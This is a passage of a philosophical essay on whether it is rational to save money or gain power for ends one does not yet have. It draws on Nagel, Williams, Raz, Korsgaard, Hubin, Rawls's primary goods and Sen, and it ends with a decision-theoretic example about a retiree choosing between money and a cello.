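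Critics have doubted how far the results extend beyond the laboratory. Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning*, a post on a consultancy's blog, complains that the scope was narrow and the generalisation far too great. But Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that he and his colleagues claimed only that the result might apply directly to real life. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, they also speculated that overearning is left over from a time when people accumulated things to survive, though none of the three experiments tests this.

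A more important difference from the saver's case is that the experimenters deliberately removed the ordinary reasons for earning more than one needs, such as emergencies and heirs. Participants also knew exactly what the rewards were for, since the chocolates were to be eaten within five minutes. So the experiments can't show whether it is reasonable to save for unknown uses. They do give the saver some reason to wonder whether he made all his deposits as thoughtfully as he supposes, since people seem able to go on accumulating for no reason.

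A better experiment for his case would pay people in tokens for a shop whose stock they had not seen. Halfway through, the experimenters could tell some participants that the shop sold only things they had earlier said they would never want. The tokens would buy as much as before, but anyone who had been earning them to buy things later would have a reason to stop. People who pressed the key from habit might carry on until someone asked them why, while people who had come to want the tokens for their own sake would carry on even after being asked.

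## Whether ends not yet held can give reasons now

Suppose the saver makes his deposits so that he can buy things he will want later but does not want yet, and not from habit or love of money. His friend can still ask why a want he does not have should give him any reason to save today, when the holidays he gave up would have satisfied wants he did have.

The question is easier to examine when we can name the later end. A nineteen-year-old history student has no wish to be a doctor. But several of her relatives took up medicine after other careers, and she can see that she might do the same at twenty-eight. If she saved £50 a month until then, she would have £5,400 towards the cost of training, before interest. She also has plenty of other uses for £50 a month.

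If she already wanted to be a doctor in nine years' time, she would be like the customer saving for a boat. But she has no such aim for the savings to serve.

Suppose a nineteen-year-old woman does not yet want to practise medicine but will at twenty-eight. Thomas Nagel held that the reason she will have then already counts now. Bernard Williams held that it counts now only if it connects to something she already cares about. For Joseph Raz, the value of practising medicine can give her a reason whether or not she ever makes it her end.

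### Nagel on prudence

The English philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of a man who isn't hungry now but goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. The obvious explanation is that he has a present desire not to be hungry tomorrow, and that this desire gives him his reason to shop. If all reasons rest on present desires, as many philosophers have thought, then prudence is just one more thing a person may or may not want.

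Nagel, an American philosopher, attacked this view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He began by distinguishing unmotivated desires, which simply come to us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by deliberating. Charles Pigden illustrates the difference in *A Niggle at Nagel* with someone who wants a good time tonight and decides she wants to go to the cinema. Her desire to go to the cinema is motivated, while her desire for a good time is unmotivated in this deliberation.

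Nagel agreed that the shopper wants to avoid hunger tomorrow. In the passage Pigden quotes, Nagel says that if the prospect of future happiness moves someone to act, we can properly say that he desires his future happiness. But we say this *because* the prospect moved him, so the desire need not help explain why it did. The desire is a necessary condition of his acting, "but only a logically necessary condition". The same thing explains both the desire and the shopping, and it may simply be the fact that he will need to eat.

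Nagel held that if someone will have a reason to do something later, he already has a reason to prepare for it. In his example, someone who is going to Rome will have a reason to speak Italian once he arrives. He will be able to do so only if he has learned some beforehand, so he has a reason to learn it now.

Nagel thought that a traveller who knows he will be in a Roman pharmacy, unable to ask for what he needs, makes a mistake if he doesn't study Italian beforehand, even if he has no present interest in how his stay goes. On the view Nagel was attacking, the traveller makes no mistake, because without that present interest he has no reason to study.

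If the student is going to want to be a doctor, then, she will have a reason at twenty-eight to pay for her training, and she already has a reason to save for it. She has this reason to save even if she doesn't yet want to be a doctor and has no general wish for her later projects to succeed.

Nagel's principle starts from a reason that there *will* be. The traveller will have one because her trip is settled, but her change of career isn't settled. If she never comes to want to practise medicine, there may be no later reason for her to prepare for. A defender of Nagel could give the later reason less weight the less likely it is, but ends that are barely possible would then give her almost no reason now.

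Her savings may also affect what she comes to want. With £5,400 in the bank, she might read a medical school's prospectus that she would otherwise have thrown away, and decide to study medicine as a result. Her saving would then have led to her goal, whereas the traveller learns Italian because he is already going to Rome. Nagel's principle covers preparing for reasons one will have later, but she also has to decide whether to bring those reasons about.

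People would not think of preparing for some of their later wants. If the student learned that a cult would brainwash her at twenty-eight and that she would then long to build it a temple, she would hardly start saving for one now. Nagel could reply that even at twenty-eight she would have no reason to build it. But he would then have to explain why this want gives her no reason when the want to practise medicine does, and the fact that she will have both wants does not explain the difference.

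### Pigden's criticism

Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy all drew on Nagel's passage about desire in their own accounts of moral reasons. Pigden thinks that they should not have trusted it. He reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. Someone does X because she believes that it will probably bring about Y.
2. It is a conceptual truth that anyone who does this desires Y.
3. So she desires Y.
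4. So her desire is nothing more than her acting on the belief, and we need not suppose that it helped to cause her action.

Pigden objects to the last step of Nagel's argument. It is also a conceptual truth that a son has, or has had, parents, but nobody would conclude that John's parents had no part in producing him. Likewise, if acting on a belief entails having a desire, this may be because beliefs move people only with the help of desires. The shopper's desire to avoid hunger could then be one of the causes of his trip, as most people would ordinarily suppose.

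Perhaps Nagel only wanted to refute people who thought the desire theory true by definition. Pigden replies that even this would work only if desire were not a causal concept, and he surveyed 139 first-year students to find out whether people think of it as one. In one case, Alice flips a switch because she believes it will turn on the light. About 72 per cent of the students at Oxford Brookes University and 89 per cent at Otago in New Zealand said that a desire for light caused her to do it. Pigden says that the survey is about how people conceive of desires, not what desires are. None of his three cases involved an end that the person did not yet have, so the answers are little evidence of what moves someone to prepare for one.

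Even if Pigden is right, the student may have a reason to save. Suppose nobody saves without a desire that helps cause the saving. Nagel could still say that if the student were fully rational, believing that she will need the money would give her this desire.

In reply to the parallel claim about altruism, Pigden argues that if beliefs can move us only with the help of a desire we already have, a callous man cannot be moved by knowing that he could relieve someone's suffering. He concludes that the suffering gives the man no reason to help, since callousness is not a defect in his reasoning. We could argue in the same way that a student indifferent to her future has no reason to save. But this assumes that her indifference is not a defect in her reasoning, and people who accept that about callousness may well doubt it about imprudence.

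### Williams on present motivations

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1979) argues that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating from motivations she already has. He calls these her subjective motivational set, which includes loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction, dispositions to value things, and projects she has committed herself to, as well as ordinary desires.

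He also counts more than the search for means as deliberation. A person may work out how to fit two aims into one week, decide which of them matters more to her, or imagine an outcome so vividly that she starts or stops wanting it. But a motivation that depends on a false belief gives her no reason. If a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the petrol in front of him is gin, he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

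The student could therefore have a reason to save for medical training that she has never noticed. Perhaps she looked after her grandfather last summer and was sorry when it ended. If she thought carefully about why, she might discover that she would like to be a doctor. But then she would be reasoning from what she already cares about. In the harder case, she will want to be a doctor at twenty-eight because of something that has not happened yet, such as an accident in which a surgeon saves her life. At nineteen, she could deliberate perfectly and still not want to practise medicine.

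She can still have a reason to save if she cares in general about how her later projects go. That concern belongs to her motivational set, and she can easily reason from it to opening a savings account. The concern also makes the general reading true of her, because she wants the money for the sake of whichever ends she will have. Most people seem to have some concern of this kind. Hers need not cover the cult's temple, since she can limit it as Zelda limited her wish for religious freedom.

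So a general concern she has now is enough to give her some reason, though perhaps not a strong one. Suppose she cares a little about her life after twenty-five and a great deal about this summer. On Williams's view, her reason to save for her late twenties is as weak as her concern for those years, even if medicine will one day matter to her more than anything does now. He held in *Persons, Character and Morality* that the right perspective on one's life is from now, and that a person's present projects are what give her an interest in having a future at all. For Nagel, a reason she is certain to have later is no weaker because she cares little about it today.

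On Williams's view, a student who has no concern at all for her later projects has no reason to save for them, though she may still need money for ends she already has. This holds even if she knows that she will want to train as a doctor, be unable to pay, and blame her younger self, as long as none of this bothers her. Williams discusses a similar person, who needs medicine but consistently denies any interest in his health. If this man has made no factual mistake, and could not reason his way to caring about his health from anything he does care about, he has no internal reason to take the medicine. But Williams adds that we seldom know all this to be true of anyone. When we insist that the man has a reason, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

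We would probably suspect the same of the student. If we became convinced we were wrong, we could still call her imprudent, which Williams thinks can be sensible. He objects only to the further charge that she is irrational, which he says "is bluff" once we stop claiming that she has an internal reason.

Williams defends this by asking how anyone could come to accept a reason that did not depend on her motivations. If something is a reason, a person must be able to act on it, so it must be able to explain what someone does. The bare fact that the student will want money at twenty-eight cannot explain her saving if nothing about it moves her. If she came to believe that this fact is a reason, her belief might explain her saving, since it would give her a new motivation. But a philosopher who thinks she had the reason all along will want her to reach this belief by deliberating correctly, and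 not because her aunt made a moving speech. Williams then asks what she could deliberate from. If she started from something she already cared about, the reason was internal, and if she did not, he cannot see how reasoning could have produced the new motivation.

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, finds serious flaws in this argument as philosophers usually interpret it. On that interpretation, Williams starts from the platitude that a reason must be able to motivate a person insofar as she is rational. He then assumes that being rational can only redirect the motivations she has. Korsgaard and others have complained that this assumption begs the question. Nagel could accept the platitude and reply that being rational just means that her later reasons can move her.

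Finlay thinks Williams was offering an analysis of what a reason is. On this analysis, to believe that a fact is a reason for you to do something is to believe that it would explain why you did it if you deliberated soundly. This may clear Williams of begging the question, but it makes the disagreement about the indifferent student partly verbal. Nagel could grant that, in this sense, she has no reason to save, and still say that she is going wrong when she foresees the whole difficulty and does nothing.

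### Raz on the value of the end

Raz agrees with Nagel that the student's reasons need not depend on what she wants now, but he doesn't think they need to depend on what she will want later either. Under his facilitative principle, anyone with an undefeated reason to do something also has a reason to carry out one of the plans that would make doing it possible, even if doing it isn't one of her ends.

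Raz defends this with a series of examples. Annabel cares only about her career, but she has a two-year-old whom she ought to feed. She plainly has a reason to buy food, though feeding the child is not one of her ends. Raz then turns to things she is free not to do. She has a reason to read Conrad's *Lord Jim*, even if she could just as well read Hardy, and so she has a reason to get a copy.

The step from food to novels is not entirely secure, because Annabel owes it to her child to buy food, whereas the student doesn't owe anyone a career in medicine. But Raz claims only that people have *some* reason to make worthwhile things possible, and another of his examples supports this. Betty moves to a large city because it has more cultural activities than a smaller one. Her choice makes sense even though modern dance is the only one she regularly takes an interest in.

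The philosopher Ulrike Heuer suggested to Raz that people like Betty have a reason to make sure that means are available in case they adopt new ends. Raz thought this was close to the truth, but he denied that such a reason depends on a prior end of finding ends, like the one the teenage Kate had. He says that rational people are open to reasons they have not considered before, and that Betty's move will make it easier for her to act on such reasons.

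On Raz's view, the student can have a reason to make a medical career possible even if she does not want one and does not care about her future. Practising medicine is worthwhile whatever her circumstances, but she has a reason to save for it only if saving would help, which it would not if the government were going to pay for everything. The plan must also have a reasonable chance of success. Raz says in a note that if someone will certainly not do something, she has no reason to prepare for it, so he agrees that a bare possibility is not enough.

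Raz thinks that the steps in a plan are only for people who have adopted it, so on his view the student has no reason to buy a stethoscope yet. Putting money into an ordinary account is more like Betty's move, because it makes many worthwhile things easier at once and doesn't seem to belong to any particular plan. If that is right, Raz's principle favours all-purpose means over specific ones for people who have not made up their minds.

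Once she adopts the end, her reason to have the money will probably become stronger. Raz describes a runner who wants to run a marathon on every day of August. Today's marathon is crucial to him, while for most of us it would only be a chance to learn what running one feels like. In the same way, the student at nineteen has only the sort of reason that anyone in her position has to keep a worthwhile career open. Nagel would say she already has the reason she will have as an aspiring doctor, which could justify giving up far more than £50 a month.

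### When many of the possible ends are worthless

Raz holds that a resource can serve many ends and still be worth very little. He imagines someone who has time to see only one of three films. All three are worth seeing, but A and B are better than C. This person has a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy one for C, except perhaps as insurance in case he cannot get into the others.

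Suppose the student can have either a voucher for any one of a thousand astrology courses or a voucher for a course in medicine, law or music. The astrology voucher serves more possible ends, but if none of them is worth pursuing, Raz's principle gives her no reason to want it. Adding another thousand astrology courses would not change this, so Pellegrino's objection that enough worthless options would outweigh a good one does not apply to Raz's view.

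Money passes this test easily, because it can pay for medical training as readily as for horoscopes. The value of power is harder to judge. Raz allows that the reason to carry out a plan can be weaker than the reason to achieve its goal, because the plan may have disadvantages of its own. One disadvantage of power is that its owner may misuse it. A man who knows that he bullies people whenever he can might do some good as head of a hospital, but he may have a better reason to turn the job down. Socrates gave Cleinias much the same warning about wealth.

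Raz's restriction depends on his claim that having a worthless end does not by itself give anyone a reason to pursue it. Schroeder (2005) questions this claim in *Instrumental Mythology*. The usual examples are a man who aims to become a prolific axe-murderer and a man who aims to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn, and most people say that neither has any reason to take the means to his end. But Schroeder points out that we usually mention reasons only when they are strong enough to be worth considering, so a very weak reason may sound like none at all. If he tells you that you have a reason to eat your car, it sounds false. It sounds slightly less absurd when he explains that your car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron and admits that this is about as poor as reasons get.

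Schroeder adds that Raz may have to accept such reasons himself. Raz says that people who fail to take the means to their ends are not functioning properly, whatever those ends are, and he treats proper functioning as an ideal. People presumably have some reason to live up to an ideal, so by the facilitative principle the murderer would have a reason to sharpen his axe, as well as a reason to give up murder.

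If Schroeder is right, the man who counts grass has a very weak reason to buy a notebook, because counting grass is his end. The student does not have that end and never will, so she doesn't have even a weak reason to buy a notebook for it. Schroeder's argument casts doubt on whether an end has to be worthwhile to give the person who holds it a reason, but it doesn't support the claim that ends nobody holds can give reasons.

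### Korsgaard and Hubin on the instrumental principle

Nagel and Raz both think the student can have reasons that do not come from her present desires. Many philosophers and economists would like to do without such reasons, and suppose that prudence requires only taking the means to one's ends. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that this cannot be right, because this requirement, the instrumental principle, does not settle which ends a person should have. The principle does not imply that anyone should aim at the greatest total satisfaction of her desires, or prefer that total to what she wants this evening.

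The student wants to spend her £50 on a concert. Saving it might do more to satisfy the desires she will have over her whole life, but it would leave this evening's desire unsatisfied, and she may not care about her total satisfaction. Korsgaard remarks that "why should I be prudent?" can need an answer as much as the more famous question of why we should be moral.

Someone might reply that people *really* want whatever will make them happiest overall. On this view, a student who spends the money is mistaken about her own desires, like someone who pours a glass of white vinegar thinking it is vodka. Korsgaard calls this idea about our real desires "not only false but hilarious", and points out that an addict obviously does want heroin. She adds that if the idea were true, nobody could be knowingly imprudent, and we would not need a principle requiring prudence.

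Korsgaard had made a more general objection in an earlier paper, *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). If a follower of Hume says only that a person ought to pursue what she really wants, Korsgaard thinks he has already gone beyond the instrumental principle. That principle only passes reasons on from ends to means, so we still need to explain why there is a reason to pursue the end.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, replies on behalf of the Humeans. He sets out three claims that seem to leave them with no reasons at all:

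- Practical reason endorses things only because they serve a person's ends.
- Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Ultimate ends are not in themselves rational or irrational.

Hubin denies that ends need reasons behind them, and he explains why with an analogy from the philosophy of law. According to H. L. A. Hart, a statute is valid if it meets the tests in a society's most basic legal rule. That rule is itself neither valid nor invalid, and people simply accept it. Hart compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris, which is the test of whether other measurements are correct but is not itself correct or incorrect. Similarly, Hubin says, a person's ultimate ends are brute facts about her psychology, and calling an action rationally advisable just means that it stands in the right relation to them.

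Hubin admits that this makes rational advice less impressive than some philosophers would like. A committed Nazi has reasons in this sense to act as Nazis do, but Hubin would urge him to act against those reasons.

This seems to answer Korsgaard's general objection for ends that a person already has, but it is less clear what it implies for the student. A statute that parliament will pass next year is not valid today. If ends work in the same way, the fact that she will want to practise medicine makes no difference to what is advisable for her now. A factory owner might prepare for next year's law, but he would do so because he already wants to avoid a fine. Similarly, the student could save because she already cares about her future, as she could on Williams's view.

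A Humean could instead count everything that a person will ever value among the brute facts about her. Saving might then be advisable for the student even if she did not care about her future, and the comparison with the metre bar does not rule this out. But Hubin also says that a person has a special relationship to this kind of advice, because it comes from her own values. At nineteen, the student does not have that relationship to advice that comes from values she will acquire at twenty-eight. If she asks why those values should govern what she does with her money today, she is repeating Korsgaard's question about prudence.

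### Avoiding the later end

Hubin describes a woman, Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She puts so much effort into this hopeless project that her other ends suffer. He argues that she has an instrumental reason to rid herself of the desire, if she can do it without too much trouble.

The student could do something similar in advance. If the danger is that she will want to be a doctor and be unable to afford the training, she could prevent herself from ever wanting to be one, perhaps by avoiding hospitals and her relatives who work in medicine. She could then spend her £50 a month on concerts.

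Nagel's principle, as far as it concerns preparing for later reasons, does not count against this plan, because if she never comes to want to practise medicine, she will have no later reason that she failed to prepare for. On Williams's view, whether she has a reason against the plan depends on what she cares about. If she only wants her later ends to be achieved, easily achieved ends will suit her very well, but if she hopes to have something worth doing at thirty, she may not want to rule out medicine. Raz can say that the plan would cut her off from a worthwhile career, although she might lose little if she had something equally good to do instead.

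It is sometimes clearly better to avoid acquiring an end than to save for it. Many people refuse a first cigarette because they don't want to become smokers, and it would be absurd for them to save for cigarettes instead. But if the student starts smoking now, she may be as likely to want cigarettes at twenty-eight as she is to want to be a doctor. If it makes sense for her to save for medical training and avoid cigarettes, the difference must come from what she cares about now or from what the two ends are worth.

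When the saver says that his money is for whatever he turns out to want, he probably means whatever he would be glad to find himself wanting. He would not want it spent on cigarettes, or on a temple for a cult that had brainwashed him. He can know that he is saving for things he would be glad to want, even if he does not yet know what they are.

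## Whether money and power serve every end

Even if the saver is right that he will later be glad to want something, and that he has a reason to prepare for it now, he is still assuming that money will help. He will have wasted thirty years of saving if he comes to want a life in which money is no use, and he will have made that life harder to achieve if money would spoil it.

The customer who is saving for a boat can check that money will help, because she can find out what boats cost. Someone who doesn't know his end has to rely on a claim about all the ends he might have. The safest claim would be that money will help with some of them and get in the way of none. Let *v* again be what the money would be worth to him if he came to have a certain end. If *v* is never negative, and is positive for at least one end he might have, the expected value of the money is positive whatever the probabilities.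 If *v* is negative for even one of the ends, he has to ask how likely that end is and how much harm the money would do, and he may have very little idea of either.

This claim is weaker than Gewirth's. He held that every purpose requires freedom and well-being, while the saver needs to know only that money will sometimes help and never hurt.

### Rawls's primary goods

The American political philosopher John Rawls relied on a claim of this sort in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society in a fair situation, which he called the original position. He called the people choosing the parties. A "veil of ignorance" keeps them from knowing their talents, their place in society or their conception of the good, meaning their view of what makes a life worth living. Each knows that he has some rational plan of life, but not what it is.

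The parties in Rawls's original position have to decide which principles would be to their advantage without knowing what they want. Rawls's solution is primary goods, which he defines as "things that every rational man is presumed to want" and says are normally useful whatever a person's plan of life. Institutions distribute the social primary goods, which are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the basis of a sense of one's own worth. Health, vigour, intelligence and imagination are natural primary goods, which institutions can influence but not hand out. Primary goods include most of what Hobbes called power.

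Rawls assumes that the parties prefer more of these goods to less, which lets them rank principles. They are like the woman who cared about her brother, her garden and the sea, except that they have forgotten what they care about. Their position is easier than the saver's in one respect, because their ends already exist.

Rawls also uses primary goods to compare people once the principles are in force. He identifies the worst-off group by its share of these goods, without asking how satisfied its members are or whether their plans are worthwhile. If the goods suited some plans much better than others, this comparison would favour people with those plans.

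Rawls acknowledges that when the veil is lifted, some of the parties may find that they have religious or other reasons for not wanting a larger share. He answers that nobody has to accept more than they want, and that nobody suffers from having a greater liberty. Economists call the assumption behind this answer free disposal. If a person can get rid of a resource at no cost, *v* cannot be negative, because anyone who would be better off without it can give it away.

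Free disposal does not make *v* positive, however, since a key that fits no lock is also easy to throw away. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* questions whether more primary goods would always be useful, and compares a plan of life to climbing Piz Palü, a mountain in the Alps. In this comparison, a climber either reaches the top or fails. Primary goods are like climbing boots, which are valuable only as tools, and a second good pair will not get the climber any higher.

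This is a fair objection to the idea that a person who knows his plan must always want more. But the parties don't know what their plans are or what those plans will require. Even if every plan can only succeed or fail, each extra pound improves the chances that a person who doesn't know what his plan will cost can afford it, at least until he has enough for the most expensive one.

### The objections of Nagel and Schwartz

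Nagel thought it a mistake to ignore one's later reasons, but in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) he objected that primary goods are more useful for some conceptions of the good than for others. They suit a person who mainly needs the means to carry out a plan of her own, such as sailing round the world. They are less useful to someone who thinks that people can live well only in a certain kind of society. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, summarises the objection as a charge of individualism. The parties may commit themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions and discover this only when the veil of ignorance is lifted.

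Suppose a woman discovers that she wants to live in a village where everyone farms the land in common and keeps the same holy days. Her share of income might buy her a field, but not neighbours who share her faith. The liberties on Rawls's list may even make things harder for her, since her neighbours have them too and can leave for the city. She might do better if everyone, including her, had less freedom to leave.

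Unequal usefulness is a problem for Rawls because he uses the goods to compare people. It is much less of a problem for the saver, who can accept that money would help him more if he took up sailing than if he joined a religious village, as long as it would not hurt him there.

*Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), by Adina Schwartz, raises an objection that free disposal doesn't resolve. According to Piper, Schwartz argued that if the parties prefer more primary goods to less, their choice will contribute to a society based on a preference for more wealth. One of them might then discover that she is a socialist and find such a society unacceptable. Giving away her own wealth wouldn't help, because she objects to living in a society where people are always trying to get richer.

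The saver is deciding what to do with his own money, not choosing principles for a whole society. If he turns out to be a socialist, he can spend his savings on the cause. Even an opponent of private wealth may therefore find it useful to have some. Friedrich Engels, for example, worked for nearly twenty years in his family's cotton business in Manchester and used the income to support Karl Marx.

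Piper points out that both objections treat the parties as real people who will live in the society they have chosen and may regret their choice. Rawls says they are theoretically defined individuals. If they are only a device for working out principles, nobody later finds that he has betrayed his convictions. But the society will still contain real socialists, who can complain about principles that rest on a preference they don't share. The saver can't be treated as a device, because he really will have to live with his choices.

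### Rawls's replies

In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls replied that his critics had misunderstood what he meant by wealth. He meant legal command over things that people can exchange to meet their needs and interests. Churches and other associations use such things as much as individuals do; a farming commune, for example, needs seed. He also distinguished wanting some wealth from wanting to be wealthy, which usually means having more than other people.

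This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only individualists need money. It doesn't help the woman who can't find neighbours, because she couldn't buy what she lacks. Rawls also replied that the original position is meant to be fair to persons, not to their conceptions of the good, and that some ways of life may attract few followers even in a just society. He seems to accept Nagel's premise that the goods are more useful for some conceptions than for others, and to deny only that the difference is unfair. He continued to reject the charge of individualism, and in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* he listed it among the misunderstandings he hoped to remove.

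Rawls also changed his account of what makes something a primary good. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens and as members of society. Such citizens have certain abilities and an interest in using them. According to Piper's *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification* (1986), the person Rawls had in mind by 1980 has overriding desires to exercise her sense of justice and to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good that she does not yet know.

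Rawls's list of goods is much the same as before, but he no longer claims that every rational person wants these goods. He can say instead that citizens need a fair share of income if they are to be free to change their minds about how to live. A hermit who wants almost no income is also a citizen, so Rawls does not have to say that the hermit is irrational or secretly has a use for income.

Whether he has answered Nagel depends on what we think of the ideal of citizenship he put in its place. People who care about being able to revise their view of life will probably accept it. Someone who thinks it is a sin even to consider leaving their faith may say the list still favours other people's ways of living.

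Rawls's new account covers what society owes the saver, but not what his savings are for. It would help him explain his saving only if he cares about being able to form and revise his ends, much as the teenage Kate cared about finding some. Many people do. If he does, this ability is already one of his ends, and he can explain why he wants money for it without any claim about all possible ends.

### Piper's dilemma

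Rawls's change fits a dilemma that Piper raises for a large family of moral theories. Piper uses "instrumentalism" for the view that a moral theory is rationally justified if following it is the best means to a person's final ends, whatever they are. A theory that passed this test would give everyone a reason to follow it, even people with nothing else in common.

One of Piper's examples is courtesy. A courteous person misses some chances to vent her irritation, but she can kick a pillow instead. People are more willing to help someone who is polite to them, and she can't know in advance whose help she will need. Courtesy therefore seems useful to almost anyone, whatever else they want. But a politician may be courteous to collect favours that he can use to ruin his enemies, and the same argument gives him a reason to be polite without showing that his politeness is morally good.

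Piper's other example is giving one's money away. This makes sense for people who care more about ending a famine than about having expensive things, but an argument based on that preference won't persuade people who don't share it. Piper calls an action like this a "shrinking means", because the fewer ends it serves, the fewer people the argument for it persuades. A defender of the argument could reply that she is speaking only to people who share her values. Piper answers that they are then persuaded by their shared values, not by the efficiency of the means. Handing out leaflets might do less to end the famine than giving money, but it would be equally "justified" as a beneficent act.

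That answer goes too far. If a woman wants to end a famine, and £50 will feed more people than a day of handing out leaflets, the greater efficiency of giving money is a reason for her to give it. Her values supply the end, but she still has to find out what will achieve it. Piper is more convincing in saying that the usefulness of a means doesn't show which ends to exclude. To exclude the politician's revenge, we have to judge that it is wrong, and we can't learn this from the fact that courtesy helps him get it.

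Rawls originally defined primary goods as useful for every rational plan. This definition faces the first half of the dilemma, because such goods are useful to a tyrant too, so their usefulness is not enough to show that a just society should provide them. His later definition considers only the plans of citizens with a sense of justice. Much of the case for providing the goods then depends on this ideal of a citizen, although their usefulness was supposed to be enough.

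The saver is deciding only for himself what to save for, so he may narrow the range of ends by his own values, as he does when he says that he would not want his money spent on a cult's temple. He would have a problem only if he argued that, because money is useful for nearly any end, everyone ought to save as he does. People who cared more about the famine could reasonably refuse.

### What different people can do with the same money

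In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people differ too much for money to help everyone with a given end equally, as the discussion so far has assumed it does. He mentioned differences in health, longevity, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and even body size, which affects how much food and clothing a person needs.

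Suppose two sisters each inherit £2,000 and want to spend the winter painting. One lives in Málaga and can work outdoors. The other lives in Aberdeen and has arthritis, so she has to heat a studio and pay someone to stretch her canvases. They have the same end and the same amount of money, but the second sister's money will run out much sooner.

Sen found an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's theory because it treats primary goods as if they *were* a person's advantage, which Sen thought was a relation between a person and goods. Rawls's difference principle gives priority to the worst off, but it measures how badly off they are by their share of primary goods. A disabled person therefore gets neither more nor less on account of the disability. Rawls had defended leaving such hard cases aside, arguing that they can distract our moral perception by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that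 hard cases do exist, and that smaller differences between people are everywhere.

Some of Rawls's defenders think he can meet this criticism. May (1995), in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods*, draws on T. M. Scanlon's idea that the urgency of a claim does not depend simply on how strongly a person wants something. May argues that this explains why a society should compensate people for disabilities but not for expensive tastes, and that it answers Sen's criticisms of primary goods. Even if May is right, the argument is about what people can claim from one another, so it doesn't change how much painting the sister in Aberdeen can get for her £2,000.

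Sen's point adds to the saver's uncertainty, because besides not knowing what he will want at seventy, he doesn't know how healthy he will be or where he will be living. *freer than others*, a review of Sen's work in the London Review of Books, observes that the same increase in a resource can do one person more good in some contexts than in others. If the saver can't walk far at seventy, a trip to Rome may cost him twice as much, and he will be glad of every deposit, but if he is too ill to leave his bed, the deposits may not get him there at all.

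These differences affect the size of *v* but rarely make it negative. They do suggest that someone unsure of his ends should look after his health as well as his money, since he will probably need to be healthy to get much out of the money.

### When a resource gets in the way

A resource can hinder an end in several ways, and being able to give it away is a better answer to some of them than to others.

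Sometimes having the resource defeats the end. A man who has taken a vow of poverty can't keep the £10,000 his aunt leaves him. If he has vowed only to own nothing, he can give the money to a hospital and be as poor as before. But the rule that Francis of Assisi wrote for his friars in 1223 forbade them to receive money at all, directly or through someone else. A friar who accepts a legacy in order to give it away has already broken the rule, so he needs to be able to refuse it.

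Rights and knowledge are harder to get rid of than money. A couple may want a marriage that neither of them could ever leave. If the law gives everyone a right to divorce, they can decide not to use it but can't give it up, so they can't have the marriage they want. This is a counterexample to Rawls's remark that nobody suffers from a greater liberty. Similarly, someone who has learned how a detective story ends can't choose to forget the ending in order to enjoy the story.

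In other cases, the resource itself would do no harm, but getting it uses up something the end requires. A man of twenty takes a job in a bank because he doesn't know what he wants and thinks he should get rich while he decides. At forty, he realises that he would have loved to be a professional footballer. He is now too old, and giving away his money won't change that. Free disposal puts him where he would be if he had spent those years in the bank and earned nothing, which is worse than where he started. It protects people who receive a windfall, but not people who have to work or wait for their money.

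Holding a resource can also change what its holder wants. Suppose a woman goes into politics because she needs to hold office to reform the prisons. After ten years, she cares mainly about staying in office, and she drops prison reform because it is unpopular with her voters. She has always been free to give up power, but that freedom does not serve her original goal once she no longer wants to use it. Mill and Simmel thought that something similar often happens to people with money.

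She could have protected her original end by publicly promising to serve only one term. The saver could tie up his money in a trust, as Zelda could do to keep hers from Dagon's priests. But the money would then lose some of the value it had for him while he was undecided.

It isn't always bad for a resource to change someone's ends. The student's savings might lead her to a medical career she loves. We can call the change a gain or a loss only after deciding which ends to judge it by. If the saver wants money for things he would be glad to find himself wanting, he could welcome a change like hers and still fear becoming like the politician.

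Finally, a resource can make its owner a target. A shopkeeper who keeps cash at home may be able to use it for anything he wants, but burglars are more likely to break in if they hear about it. The parties in the original position needn't worry about this, because Rawls assumes that everyone will comply with the principles they choose and that nobody is moved by envy. The shopkeeper can't assume either of these things, and giving the money away will make him safer only if the burglars learn that he no longer has it.

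Power is more dangerous to give up, because a person who has held it may be able to get it back. Richard II of England gave up his crown in September 1399, under pressure from the cousin who replaced him. The following January, some of his supporters rebelled to restore him, and by the end of February he had died in prison. His rivals could not be sure that he would never regain the power he had given up.

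The saver has much less to fear from what he owns. He has taken no vow, and nobody is likely to attack him for a modest bank balance. If money turned out to be no use to him, he could give it away tomorrow. But he gave up holidays he wanted at the time to save it, and giving the money away would not bring them back.

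## How much a resource is worth when its use is unknown

The saver can't get his holidays back, but he may still have been right to give them up, depending on whether the money was worth more to him than the holidays would have been. He could judge fairly well in advance what the holidays would be worth, but he had no idea what he would do with the money.

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, values a resource whose use is unknown by the sum Σ *pᵢvᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible end and *vᵢ* is what the resource's best use would be worth for that end. This is enough to show that money can be worth something before its owner has a use for it, but choosing between two resources, or between a resource and a holiday, takes more information.

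### An average over possible ends

Suppose a woman is about to retire, and her firm offers her either a sum of money or a good cello. She expects to spend her retirement learning the cello (A), travelling (B) or keeping her sister company (C), but she doesn't know which. She couldn't decently sell a present, so the cello will be useful only if she learns to play it. But the firm gets a discount on instruments, so if she does learn, its cello will be better than any she could buy with the money. Her sister lives next door and wants only conversation, so neither gift would help with C.

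| | A: cello | B: travel | C: sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Cello | 12 | 0 | 0 |

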